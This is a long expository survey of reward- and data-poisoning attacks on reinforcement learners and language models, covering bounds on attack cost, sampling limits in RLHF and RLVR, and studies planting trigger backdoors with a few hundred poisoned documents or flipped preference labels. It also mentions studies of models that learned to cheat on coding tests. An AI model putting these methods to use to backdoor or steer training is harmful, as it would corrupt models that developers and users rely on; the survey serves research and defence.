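Rakhsha and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. The first receives a complete table of rewards and plans from it. If the attacker keeps the largest single edit to that table as small as possible, that edit is between α/2 times the largest χ and the largest χ. The number α ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the possible next states overlap across all present states and actions. If actions lead to entirely different states, α can be 0, which makes the lower bound trivial.

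The second kind learns as it goes. As in the bandit attacks, its regret limits how often it departs from the target. Here the number of departures is at most of the order of its regret divided by ε, and the attacker adds at most the largest χ in contamination at each one. For a learner whose regret grows as √T, the total contamination is also of order √T.

This holds only if the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone. When the attacker edits a reward table once, raising some of those rewards often takes less total change than cutting all the others. In simulations with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues found that when they applied the smallest one-off edits online, the total change to the rewards grew linearly over time.

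In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of this work, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) let the attacker change both rewards and where actions lead, and found that combining the two lowered the cost. Changing only where actions lead can fail outright, for instance when every state gives the same reward.

### A limit on each change

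A monitoring system might miss small changes to rewards but detect large ones. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ, with no limit on the total change. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the discounted reward from taking a particular action in a particular state and choosing the best actions afterwards.

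Adding Δ to every reward raises an entry in the long run by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

and no attack within the limit can move an entry further. Two entries for the same state can therefore gain on each other by at most twice that amount. Take the gap, in each state, between the best action and the best one the attacker would accept, and let G be the largest such gap. The attack must fail in the long run if

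Δ < (1 − γ)·G / 2

and Zhang and colleagues construct one that succeeds if

Δ > (1 + γ)·G / 2

The theory doesn't determine what happens between these thresholds. The second threshold is 19 times the first when γ is 0.9, and 199 times the first when γ is 0.99.

The main example is a row of five positions. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. With γ at 0.9, the attack must fail if Δ is below 0.0069 and can succeed if Δ is above 0.132. In simulations, attacks also succeeded with Δ at 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be.

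A larger limit also lets the attacker work faster, especially if the attacker can see the learner's table. At a limit of 0.2, a fixed attack, which always makes the same change for a given state and action, left the learner off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 rounds. At a limit of 1, an attack that adapted to the table reduced this to about 30. The fixed attack depends on random exploration to take the learner to the right states, which can take time exponential in the number of states. The adaptive attacker uses rewards to lead the learner there, and needs only polynomial time if the target covers few states. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones.

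Zhang and colleagues count the rounds before the target holds, not the total contamination. Their fixed attack generally alters the rewards for target actions too, so contamination keeps accumulating after the attack has succeeded. The lower threshold rises with the gap between the best action and the alternatives, so they recommend that defenders design rewards that keep this gap wide.

### When rewards have a floor

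In a bandit problem, setting every other arm's reward to 0 makes any target with a positive average look best. This can fail when choices have consequences, because an action with no immediate reward may lead somewhere better. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove it with an environment that amounts to two rooms. The learner makes two moves per episode and either stays where it is or switches rooms, with these average rewards:

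| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the learner to always stay, must keep every reward between 0 and 1, and does not change the rewards for staying. A learner that starts in room 1 and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches to room 2 and then stays, it earns 0.6 even if the attacker cuts the reward for switching to 0. To make staying in room 1 look better, the attacker would need to set the reward for switching below −0.1, but the minimum is 0.

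The attacker could instead lower the reward for staying in room 2, but whether this keeps contamination low can depend on where episodes start. If some start in room 2, a learner that follows the target keeps collecting the lowered reward, and the contamination grows linearly. If every episode started in room 1, such a learner would never see room 2, and the attacker could lower the reward there with little contamination in the long run.

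The theorem shows that bounded rewards make some targets impossible to force, but they do not protect against every attack. If staying in room 2 were worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, the attacker could succeed by setting the switching rewards to 0. Rangi and colleagues also show that an attacker who can replace both the learner's actions and its rewards can force any policy, at a cost of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

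If rewards have no lower limit, the attacker can force the behaviour by changing rewards alone. The attacker makes the reward for every non-target action so low that even the best possible future could not make up for it. In an episode of H steps, the penalty at step h must cover the difference between the best and worst average rewards for each of the H − h remaining steps. The attacker can estimate those averages by observation and does not need to know where actions lead. Against any learner whose regret is of order √T, the contamination is also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This is more than the log T of the bandit attacks because the theorem allows the learner larger regret.

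An earlier attack for unknown environments required more contamination. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers L learners that take turns in the same environment. The attacker gives the first few learners rewards decided by a coin flip, which makes them try every action in every state often enough to reveal how the environment works. The attacker then uses those observations against the remaining learners. As Rangi and colleagues restate the result, the total contamination is of order T·log L + L·√T, up to further logarithmic factors. The first term comes from exploration and grows linearly with T, the length of each run. Rangi and colleagues' attacker avoids this term by imposing a larger penalty instead of learning where actions lead.

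### Options that share features

In the bandit problems so far, a reward from one arm gave the learner no information about the others. Many recommendation systems generalise from one item to others. In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of numbers called features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every arm. The learner estimates the weights, so each reward affects its estimate for every arm that shares a feature.

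Suppose a site has three headlines. One is entirely about politics, with features (1, 0), and one is entirely about sport, with features (0, 1). The third touches on both, with features (0.4, 0.4). The true weights are 0.5 for politics and 0.3 for sport, so the click rates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32. An attacker wants the site to show the mixed headline.

In an ordinary bandit, erasing enough clicks on politics would do it. Here, suppose the attacker makes politics appear to have a click rate of 0.2. The mixed headline still gets its genuine 0.32, and a site that fits weights to those two figures will conclude that sport has a weight of 0.6:

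0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.32

It will therefore switch to sport. If the attacker suppresses sport as well, no pair of weights fits all three click rates. The more often the site shows the mixed headline, the closer that headline's clicks bring the sum of the two weights to 0.8. With that sum, at least one weight must be 0.4 or more, so politics or sport looks better than the mixed headline by at least 0.08. To hold the site on the mixed headline, the attacker must also keep altering that headline's clicks.

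A small change to the features reverses this, even though the readers, headlines and click rates stay the same. Suppose only the mixed headline has a photograph, which is recorded as a third feature with a value of 0.4 and has no real effect on clicks. If the attacker erases every click on politics and sport, weights of 0, 0 and 0.8 fit the altered data perfectly, and the site attributes all of the mixed headline's clicks to the photograph. The site then settles on that headline, and the attacker has to erase clicks only on the rare occasions when the site tries the others.

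*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives a condition that separates the two cases for linear bandits. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends it to linear Markov decision processes, where the average rewards and the next-state probabilities are both linear in the features of a state and action.

### A test for whether an attack is affordable

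Their test is an optimisation problem. Let φ(s, a) be the list of d features for action a in state s, θₕ the true reward weights at step h, and π† the target policy. The attacker looks for false weights θ†ₕ that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

1. Q†ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†ₕ(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the total reward the learner would expect, under the false weights, from taking an action and then following the target policy. The first two constraints apply at every step and in every state the target policy can reach. The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions.

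The first constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. The second keeps the reward for target actions at its true value, so the attacker alters no rewards while the learner behaves as intended. The third limits the size of the false weights to the range the model allows for true weights. In the headline example, the second constraint fixes the sum of the two weights at 0.8, and the largest possible ε is −0.08. With the photograph, ε can be at least 0.32. For the two rooms, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a value of −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 in that example.

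If the largest ε is positive, the attack works much as it does on bandits. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker computes rewards from the false weights. The target policy then appears optimal by a fixed margin, so a learner with sublinear regret departs from it in only o(T) of T episodes, and the attacker's cost is also sublinear.

If the largest ε is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the cost of a successful attack must be proportional to T, and they call the problem intrinsically robust. For negative values, the proof considers LSVI-UCB, a version of UCB for linear Markov decision processes. If an attack with sublinear cost succeeded, this learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode, and its data on target actions would be mostly genuine rewards. Its estimates would then give false weights that satisfy the constraints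 with ε at zero or above, which contradicts the assumption that none exist. In the headline example, the contradiction is the sum of 0.8.

This proof does not fully establish that robustness depends on the environment alone, for two reasons. First, a problem counts as attackable only if one method works on every low-regret learner, so a single resistant learner makes it robust, even though another learner might still be steered with little poisoning. Second, when the largest ε is exactly zero, the proof covers only attacks that use the kind of false weights in the program.

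A finding of robustness also applies only to one exact target policy. An attacker may accept any of several actions in some states. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how to search the resulting set of policies for the one with the largest margin, provided that they all visit the same states. An operator who has shown that one harmful policy is out of reach would therefore still have to check similar policies.

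The test requires full knowledge of the environment. For an attacker without that knowledge, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage method. The attacker first uses provisional rewards to steer the learner to the target policy over about √T episodes, then uses what it learned from those episodes to design a lasting penalty for other actions. Under certain technical conditions, the attack cost is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If the method finds no suitable penalty, other attacks may still work.

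### Tests on simulated control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear, then applied their test to the result. They chose a target policy for each of three standard simulated tasks: making a two-legged robot run backwards, making a car climb the wrong hill, and holding a pendulum out sideways instead of upright. Training the features involves chance, so different runs on the same task produced different features, some of which the test classified as vulnerable and others as robust. For each task, they collected 100 cases of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

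| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attacker reached the target | Predicted robust: attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The prediction was right in most cases, but it was less reliable when it labelled a case robust, which is when a defender would want to depend on it. Between 7 and 12 per cent of the cases predicted to be robust still ended with the attacker's policy. The cost of the attack levelled off in every case predicted to be vulnerable and kept rising in 92 to 95 per cent of those predicted to be robust. The curves cover 20,000 episodes, which is enough to suggest a growth rate but not to establish it.

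Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantee applies to the learned linear representation and may not hold for the original task. Their results support this caution, since the same robot with the same target was vulnerable under some learned features and robust under others. An operator who retrained the features would have to repeat the test.

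## Which bandit assumptions hold in large model training

The theorems showing that an attacker can control a bandit learner with little total corruption of the rewards assume that the learner tries every option and that the attacker can keep intervening. Language-model training usually meets neither assumption, and it differs from the bandit setting in several other ways. Some of these differences protect the model, and others help the attacker.

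| Assumption in the theorems | In language-model training | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The learner tries every arm | Mostly fails: the model rarely samples unlikely responses | Harder: a reward for a rare response may never take effect |
| Each arm has its own estimate | Fails: one network serves all prompts | Mixed: a behaviour can spread, but clean data can also hold it back |
| The run is very long | Often fails: some runs last only dozens of updates | Unclear: constants matter more than growth rates |
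| The attacker sees every choice and acts throughout | Holds for some insiders, but not for annotators or data suppliers | Mixed: the attacker cannot adapt, but one false record can act many times |
| The target applies everywhere | Often fails: the attacker may want only one slice of prompts | Easier: few genuine records may contradict the false ones |

### How far the reward has to move

The KL penalty in RLHF determines how large a change in reward an attacker needs. For a single prompt and a starting model π₀, also called the reference model, the best policy maximises

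Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all responses y, and τ is the weight of the penalty (β in the RLHF objective above). *On-Policy Self-Distillation* *with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. The probabilities must sum to one, so the proof adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

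r(y) − τ·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the form behind DPO, with π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ).

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the reward for one response, which would otherwise have had probability p. This multiplies the response's weight by exp(δ/τ) and leaves the other weights alone. If its new probability is q, then

q/(1 − q) = exp(δ/τ) · p/(1 − p)

δ = τ·[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

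The required change in reward is therefore τ times the change in log-odds. With τ at 0.1, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one half takes 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4 reward units. If a reward model scored two responses equally, adding 1.4 to one score would make the model predict that people prefer that response 80 per cent of the time. A response ten times rarer would need only another 0.23.

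A pass-or-fail verifier can add at most 1 to a reward. With τ at 0.1, that multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million probability to only 2.2 per cent. With τ at 0.01, the same false pass would make the response almost certain. No reward can raise the probability of a response if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

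These figures describe the exact optimum, which training only approximates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that even an unbiased estimate of the penalty can produce biased updates, depending on how developers use it.

### Rewards act only on sampled responses

Training may never get near that optimum, because a response's reward has no effect until the model generates that response. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that the objective averages rewards over responses the model itself generates.

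Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and made five passes through the data. That gives

200 × 8 × 5 = 8,000 responses

A response with a constant probability of one in a million would appear 0.008 times on average, so it has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing even once. If it never appears, the size of its reward does not affect training.

Specific responses easily become this rare. A response that requires ten choices in a row, each with a one-in-four chance, has a probability of about one in a million. If something in the prompt raised each chance to one in two, the probability would be about one in a thousand, and the response would appear about eight times in 8,000 samples.

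UCB avoids the problem because its bonus eventually makes it retry every neglected arm. Language-model training has weaker ways to explore. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it relies mainly on random sampling of tokens. Developers can raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, or add an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from settling on one response. Neither method guarantees that the model will try every possible response.

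Drawing more samples is also an inefficient remedy, because most of them are responses that were already likely. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) restarts generation from chosen points partway through a response. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead rewards novelty, but leaves open which exploration techniques can scale to modern language models. Any method that finds rare correct answers more often would presumably also find rare answers that an attacker rewards.

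Even with unlimited samples, a rare response would gain ground slowly at first. Take a model that chooses between a target response, with probability p, and one alternative, and let z be the target's log-odds. The average reward rises with z at the rate

p·(1 − p)·(difference in reward)

The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half, but about 250,000 times smaller when p is one in a million. In supervised training on a written example, by contrast, the log-probability of the example rises with z at the rate 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare response. An attacker who can write example responses is therefore not limited by the small factor p·(1 − p).

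The bottleneck also invalidates a step in the bandit proofs, which limit how much the attacker must change the rewards by assuming that the learner has low regret on the altered rewards. A model that never finds the target response has high regret on those rewards. Its failure to find rare responses protects it from the attack, but would also make it miss a rare correct answer.

An experiment by Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fits this account. They tried to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Flipping 5 per cent of the reward model's training labels had almost no effect after PPO. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples in the earlier supervised stage worked at first, but clean PPO then removed nearly all the effect. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest,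 which had 1.7 billion parameters.

The supervised stage probably made the behaviour common enough for PPO to sample, and the poisoned reward model then reinforced it. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean round of DPO between the two stages, it largely suppressed the behaviour, and training with the poisoned reward model did not bring it back. DPO doesn't need to sample the behaviour, because it trains on responses already in the data set. In their tests, flipping 2 per cent of DPO's labels was enough to produce the behaviour without help from an earlier stage.

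In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour already appeared in 9 to 25 per cent of responses to triggered prompts before training. At those rates, 8,000 samples would contain roughly 700 to 2,000 examples. The attack also selected tasks on which substitute models had shown the behaviour while solving them. Without that selection, success on one benchmark fell from 59 to 9.3 per cent.

Users can also get round the bottleneck, because they write the prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) designed prompts that led three models to give the attacker's chosen answer in 43 to 68 per cent of samples. For such an attack to matter, though, the behaviour must carry over to other people's prompts.

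### Short runs and one-off attackers

Some language-model runs are very short. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models to cheat on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using 24 updates. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, which made cheating easier to sample. When T is 24, log T is 3.2, √T is 4.9 and T^(2/3) is 8.3. These values are too close together for the growth rate to determine how much poisoning an attack needs.

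Even in a larger run, the model may answer each prompt only 40 times, if it gives eight responses per prompt in each of five passes. A learner with separate estimates for each prompt would have little time to converge. A language model learns faster because it applies what it learns from one prompt to others, but the bandit theorems do not describe this.

The theorems also assume that the attacker can respond to each choice the learner makes. An insider who can change scores before the policy update may be able to do this. An annotator usually finishes labelling before policy training begins, and a data supplier cannot revise a task after delivering it. A user sees the model's answers only to their own prompts, and their ratings take effect at a later update.

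An attacker who can act only once is less limited in RLHF than in the bandit attack that planted fake records before launch, where genuine rewards diluted the fake ones. In RLHF, the reward model typically stays fixed during policy training, so an error introduced by flipped labels can affect scores throughout the run. Some dilution returns if developers collect fresh labels and refit the reward model.

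A false reference answer likewise affects every attempt at its task, which is 40 rewards in the example above. The number of poisoned labels or tasks can therefore be much smaller than the number of altered rewards that reach the model.

### One network for every prompt

In a language model, a reward for one response changes parameters that all prompts share. Suppose a small gradient update rewards response y to prompt x. The log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ then changes by roughly

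step size × advantage × [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)]

The term in brackets is the inner product of two gradients, and it measures whether the same parameter changes favour both responses. If it is positive, the rewarded behaviour spreads to the second prompt. If it is negative, the second response becomes less likely, and if it is near zero, that response's probability barely changes.

Learned behaviour can spread well beyond the training tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained on coding tasks that allowed cheating also cheated on tasks they had not been trained on, and earlier training meant to shape the models' character did not prevent it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on minor reward hacks led to new kinds of hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. These are cases of reward hacking, but poisoned rewards change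 the same shared parameters.

How far a behaviour spreads depends partly on what the model already treats as similar. In *PoisonForge* (2026), which used supervised training, ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led models to write 39 different years on average. When the examples contained people's names instead, models produced only four to nine names, mostly repeating two or three from the examples.

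Sharing can also let an attacker succeed with fewer flipped labels. Kusaka and colleagues analyse a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of n features. The labels affect the fitted weights only through n totals. Many sets of flips therefore produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the smallest. The attacker has the most freedom when there are far more labelled comparisons than features.

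Clean data can suppress a behaviour on ordinary prompts but may leave it intact on prompts that contain a trigger. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are a + b·t, where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Clean refusals push a down, while poisoned records push a + b up. If a is −6 and b is 8, the model gives the harmful answer to 88 per cent of triggered prompts and 0.25 per cent of the rest. More refusals without the trigger would lower a but would not directly lower b, as refusals with the trigger would.

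An attacker may want the behaviour on only some prompts, but by the standard of the bandit theorems, an attack that controlled every response to 1 per cent of prompts would fail.

The attacker may not need the behaviour to be common within the slice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) count an attack on a prompt as successful if the behaviour appears at least once in 32 responses, since a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times. A behaviour with a 1 per cent chance per response would pass that test 28 per cent of the time. With τ at 0.1, raising the behaviour's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent takes 0.92 reward units, rather than the 1.4 needed to make it common.

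### A fraction or a number of records

An attack that needs a fixed fraction of the training data becomes harder as data sets grow, but one that needs a fixed number of records does not. The strongest evidence for a fixed number comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each model's training data contained between 6 billion and 260 billion clean tokens and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of these settings.

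In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, but 100 were not. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to an attack with a fixed number of poisoned examples.

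The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs still depends on the behaviour and on later training. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, then put the model through clean supervised training, DPO and GRPO. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the attack succeeded on 20 per cent of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the data, it succeeded on only 1.4 per cent, despite using ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. Each figure comes from a single training run. The amount of data was also fixed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their fraction.

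The number of poisoned records and their share of the data can both matter, depending on whether genuine records contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker adds 250 false preference labels to one slice of the data. If the slice has no genuine labels, nothing directly contradicts the false ones, however much clean data exists elsewhere. If it has 1,000 genuine labels that all favour the other response, the false labels make up 20 per cent of the slice. A reward model that fits the slice separately would still score the genuinely preferred response higher, by log(1,000/250), or about 1.4. A rare trigger is useful to an attacker partly because it creates a slice with almost no genuine records.

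Souly and colleagues tested poisoned documents, not rewards, so their number may not apply to reward poisoning. A poisoned document contains the behaviour itself, so the model can learn from it however unlikely the behaviour was before, whereas a false reward can reinforce the behaviour only once the model has produced it. In RLHF, the false labels must also change the reward model enough to affect its scores, and the KL penalty then limits the change in the policy.

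Guo and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) while holding the number of poisoned tasks constant, and the attack worked about equally well at each amount. But their attack rewarded a behaviour that the model already sampled often. In their standard set-up, they also trained for five full passes over the data, so each poisoned task produced the same number of rewards however large the data set was. If a developer instead fixed the total number of updates, each poisoned task would come up less often as the clean data grew.

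Hillel and colleagues also found that the absolute number of poisoned records mattered most when they trained models on user ratings. With 100 poisoned records among 10,000 clean ones, models chose the false answer in 73 per cent of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34 per cent without poisoning. Their main training method learns from stored responses and does not sample new ones, so this result does not test the bottleneck either. On open questions about the same kind of false claim, the models mostly went back to their earlier answers, even with many more poisoned records.

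## Poisoned preference labels and user feedback

An attacker can poison preference data by adding false records or by reversing genuine labels. Theorists have calculated how few of either would be enough to force a behaviour if training always found the exact optimum. In experiments on language models, 200 poisoned records sometimes changed nearly all of a model's answers on a topic and sometimes almost none. The outcome depended largely on whether the attacker could write the responses and on how the experimenters questioned the model.

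### How many pairs an attacker must add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) count the preference pairs an attacker must add to bring a trained model close to a target policy. They assume the attacker knows the full training set-up and can write two responses whose features differ by any chosen amount. They model rewards as weighted sums of features, and the log-probabilities of responses in the same way, apart from rescaling. Training includes a penalty of strength λ, which keeps the reward weights small in RLHF and keeps the policy's parameters near those of the reference model in DPO.

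Suppose there is no genuine data and the attacker wants the reward model to end up with weights w. Let x be the lead, in reward, that these weights give the preferred response of a pair. If the attacker submits n copies of that pair, the fitted weights settle at w when

n · x/(1 + eˣ) = λ·‖w‖²

The left side is the pull of the false pairs, and the right side is the resistance of the penalty. A pair has little pull if x is near 0, because its responses hardly differ, or if x is large, because the model already agrees with the label. A pair's pull peaks at 0.278, when x is about 1.28, so the attacker needs about 3.6·λ·‖w‖² pairs.

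Genuine data usually raise this number. At the weights the attacker wants, the genuine labels pull the reward model back towards what people actually preferred, and the attacker must add enough pairs to cancel that pull. If the genuine labels already lead to the target policy, the attacker needs no pairs at all. In the worst case the pull grows in proportion to the number of genuine pairs, N. For single responses to prompts, Nika and colleagues' upper bound is then

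3.6 × (λ·‖w‖² + 2N·‖w‖)

The KL penalty also affects how many pairs the attacker needs, because moving the policy further from the reference model takes larger differences in reward. Let D be the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's. If rewards and policies use the same features, the reward weights must have size β·D, which is the log-odds rule from the previous section applied to parameters. Without genuine data, the attacker then needs about 3.6·λ·β²·D² pairs for RLHF and 3.6·λ·D² for DPO. With β at 0.1, λ at 1 and D at 10, that is about 4 pairs for RLHF and 360 for DPO.

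DPO looks far more resistant than RLHF in this example because of how the penalty is applied. RLHF applies λ to the reward weights, whereas DPO applies it to changes in the policy's parameters, which are ten times as large as the reward weights when β is 0.1. The gap might disappear if a developer tuned the two penalties separately.

The bounds are less informative when the dataset also contains genuine pairs. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of genuine pairs, since in principle all of them could happen to help the attacker. With 10,000 genuine pairs, the lower bound in the example falls from 360 to below zero, so it rules nothing out. The upper bound for RLHF rises to about 72,000 pairs, roughly seven times the number of genuine pairs.

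Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF. When genuine data dominate, the DPO bound grows with the square of D and the RLHF bound grows roughly in proportion to D. They conclude that DPO resists poisoning better, relative to RLHF, the further the target is from the reference model. The ratio must exceed one for the theorem to prove that poisoning DPO takes more pairs than poisoning RLHF. With the same β and λ and 10,000 genuine pairs, D would have to be about 2,000 instead of 10.

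### How few labels an attacker must flip

A dishonest annotator can only reverse labels, and Kusaka and colleagues show how to find the smallest set of reversals that produces a given reward model.

Take a reward model with one feature, the length of a response in hundreds of words, and six pairs of responses. In pairs A to D, one response is 100 words longer than the other. In pairs E and F, one is 400 words longer. The annotators preferred the shorter response in every pair except F. If d is the difference in length and r the reward per hundred words, the fitted value of r satisfies

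sum of d × P(longer response preferred) = sum of d over the pairs where annotators preferred the longer response

where each probability is 1/(1 + exp(−r·d)). The right side is 4, from pair F alone, and the solution is r = −0.24. The reward model penalises length.

An attacker who wants longer responses could reverse the labels on A, B, C and D, which raises the right side to 8 and makes r +0.24. Reversing only the label on E has the same effect. The two sets of labels therefore produce exactly the same reward model, even though they disagree on five of the six pairs.

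With n features there are n such totals, and the attacker has to match all of them. Kusaka and colleagues write the problem as

minimise Σ|ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φζ₀, with every label probability between 0 and 1

Here ζ₀ lists the changes in an initial plan of attack, and ζ lists the changes in a smaller one. Each row of the table Φ holds the differences in one feature across all the pairs, so in the example Φ is the single row (1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4). The quantity to minimise is convex and the constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem. If there are fewer pairs than features, usually only the initial plan meets every constraint, so the attack cannot be reduced.

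The theory allows fractional changes to labels. It also assumes that the developer fits the reward model perfectly, that the attacker knows the model's features, and that those features stay fixed during training. Under these conditions, a model with a richer set of features is at least as hard to poison as one with a simpler set.

That protection may disappear when training also changes the features. In the best case for the attacker, the features adapt so that only one total matters, as in the example. Kusaka and colleagues consider this case too pessimistic for real training, which may produce a different reward model that fits the labels equally well.

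To test whether fewer flipped labels could have the same effect, Kusaka and colleagues started from RankPoison, an existing attack that reverses labels to make a model write longer responses. RankPoison flipped 5 per cent of the labels in two public data sets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) and HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs). The researchers then computed a smaller set of flips, trained models with DPO on each poisoned version of the data, and compared the length of their responses with that of models trained on the original labels.

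| Data set and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

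The larger data set allowed a larger reduction in label flips, as the theory predicts, but the reduced attack also had less effect there. For Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30 per cent fewer flips and lost half the effect, so each flip achieved less on average. A fairer test would compare it with RankPoison at that smaller number of flips.

A third data set had only 3,820 pairs, and Kusaka and colleagues kept a fifth of them for testing. That left fewer training pairs than the models had features (between 3,072 and 5,120), and the method saved no flips. In simulations with random features, the method began to save flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

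### Backdoors in preference data

Early experiments showed that preference labels could carry a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained models with PPO on data that favoured harmful responses whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the trigger then made the models comply with harmful requests of every kind. A backdoor version of RankPoison, by Wang and colleagues, used a trigger to make the model's responses unusually long. PoisonBench, by Fu and colleagues (2024), tested two kinds of attack on many models, one that inserts chosen content, such as a brand name, and one that weakens a quality such as helpfulness. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) report in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that PoisonBench found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the effect, and that models often reacted to variations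 of the trigger not seen in training.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, report that Rando and Tramèr's attack needed 3 to 4 per cent of the data. They tried the same kind of backdoor with DPO on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness. They needed to poison a similar share when they chose pairs at random. They then used a model trained on clean data to pick the pairs with the most influence on training.

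After 0.5 per cent of the pairs (about 212) were poisoned in this way, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's triggered responses at an average of 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Poisoning 4 per cent at random gave nearly the same score, 3.43. The targeted attack needed five passes through the data to reach its score. After two passes, it scored only 2.09, against 1.99 for the same number of pairs chosen at random. The attacker also needs access to the right model, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models.

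The attack was much harder without a trigger. On Mistral 7B, the attacker had to poison 25 per cent of the pairs, chosen for influence, to match the effect of poisoning 50 per cent at random. An attack without a trigger has to outweigh the genuine labels across the whole dataset, because it has no trigger to mark out a slice with few of them.

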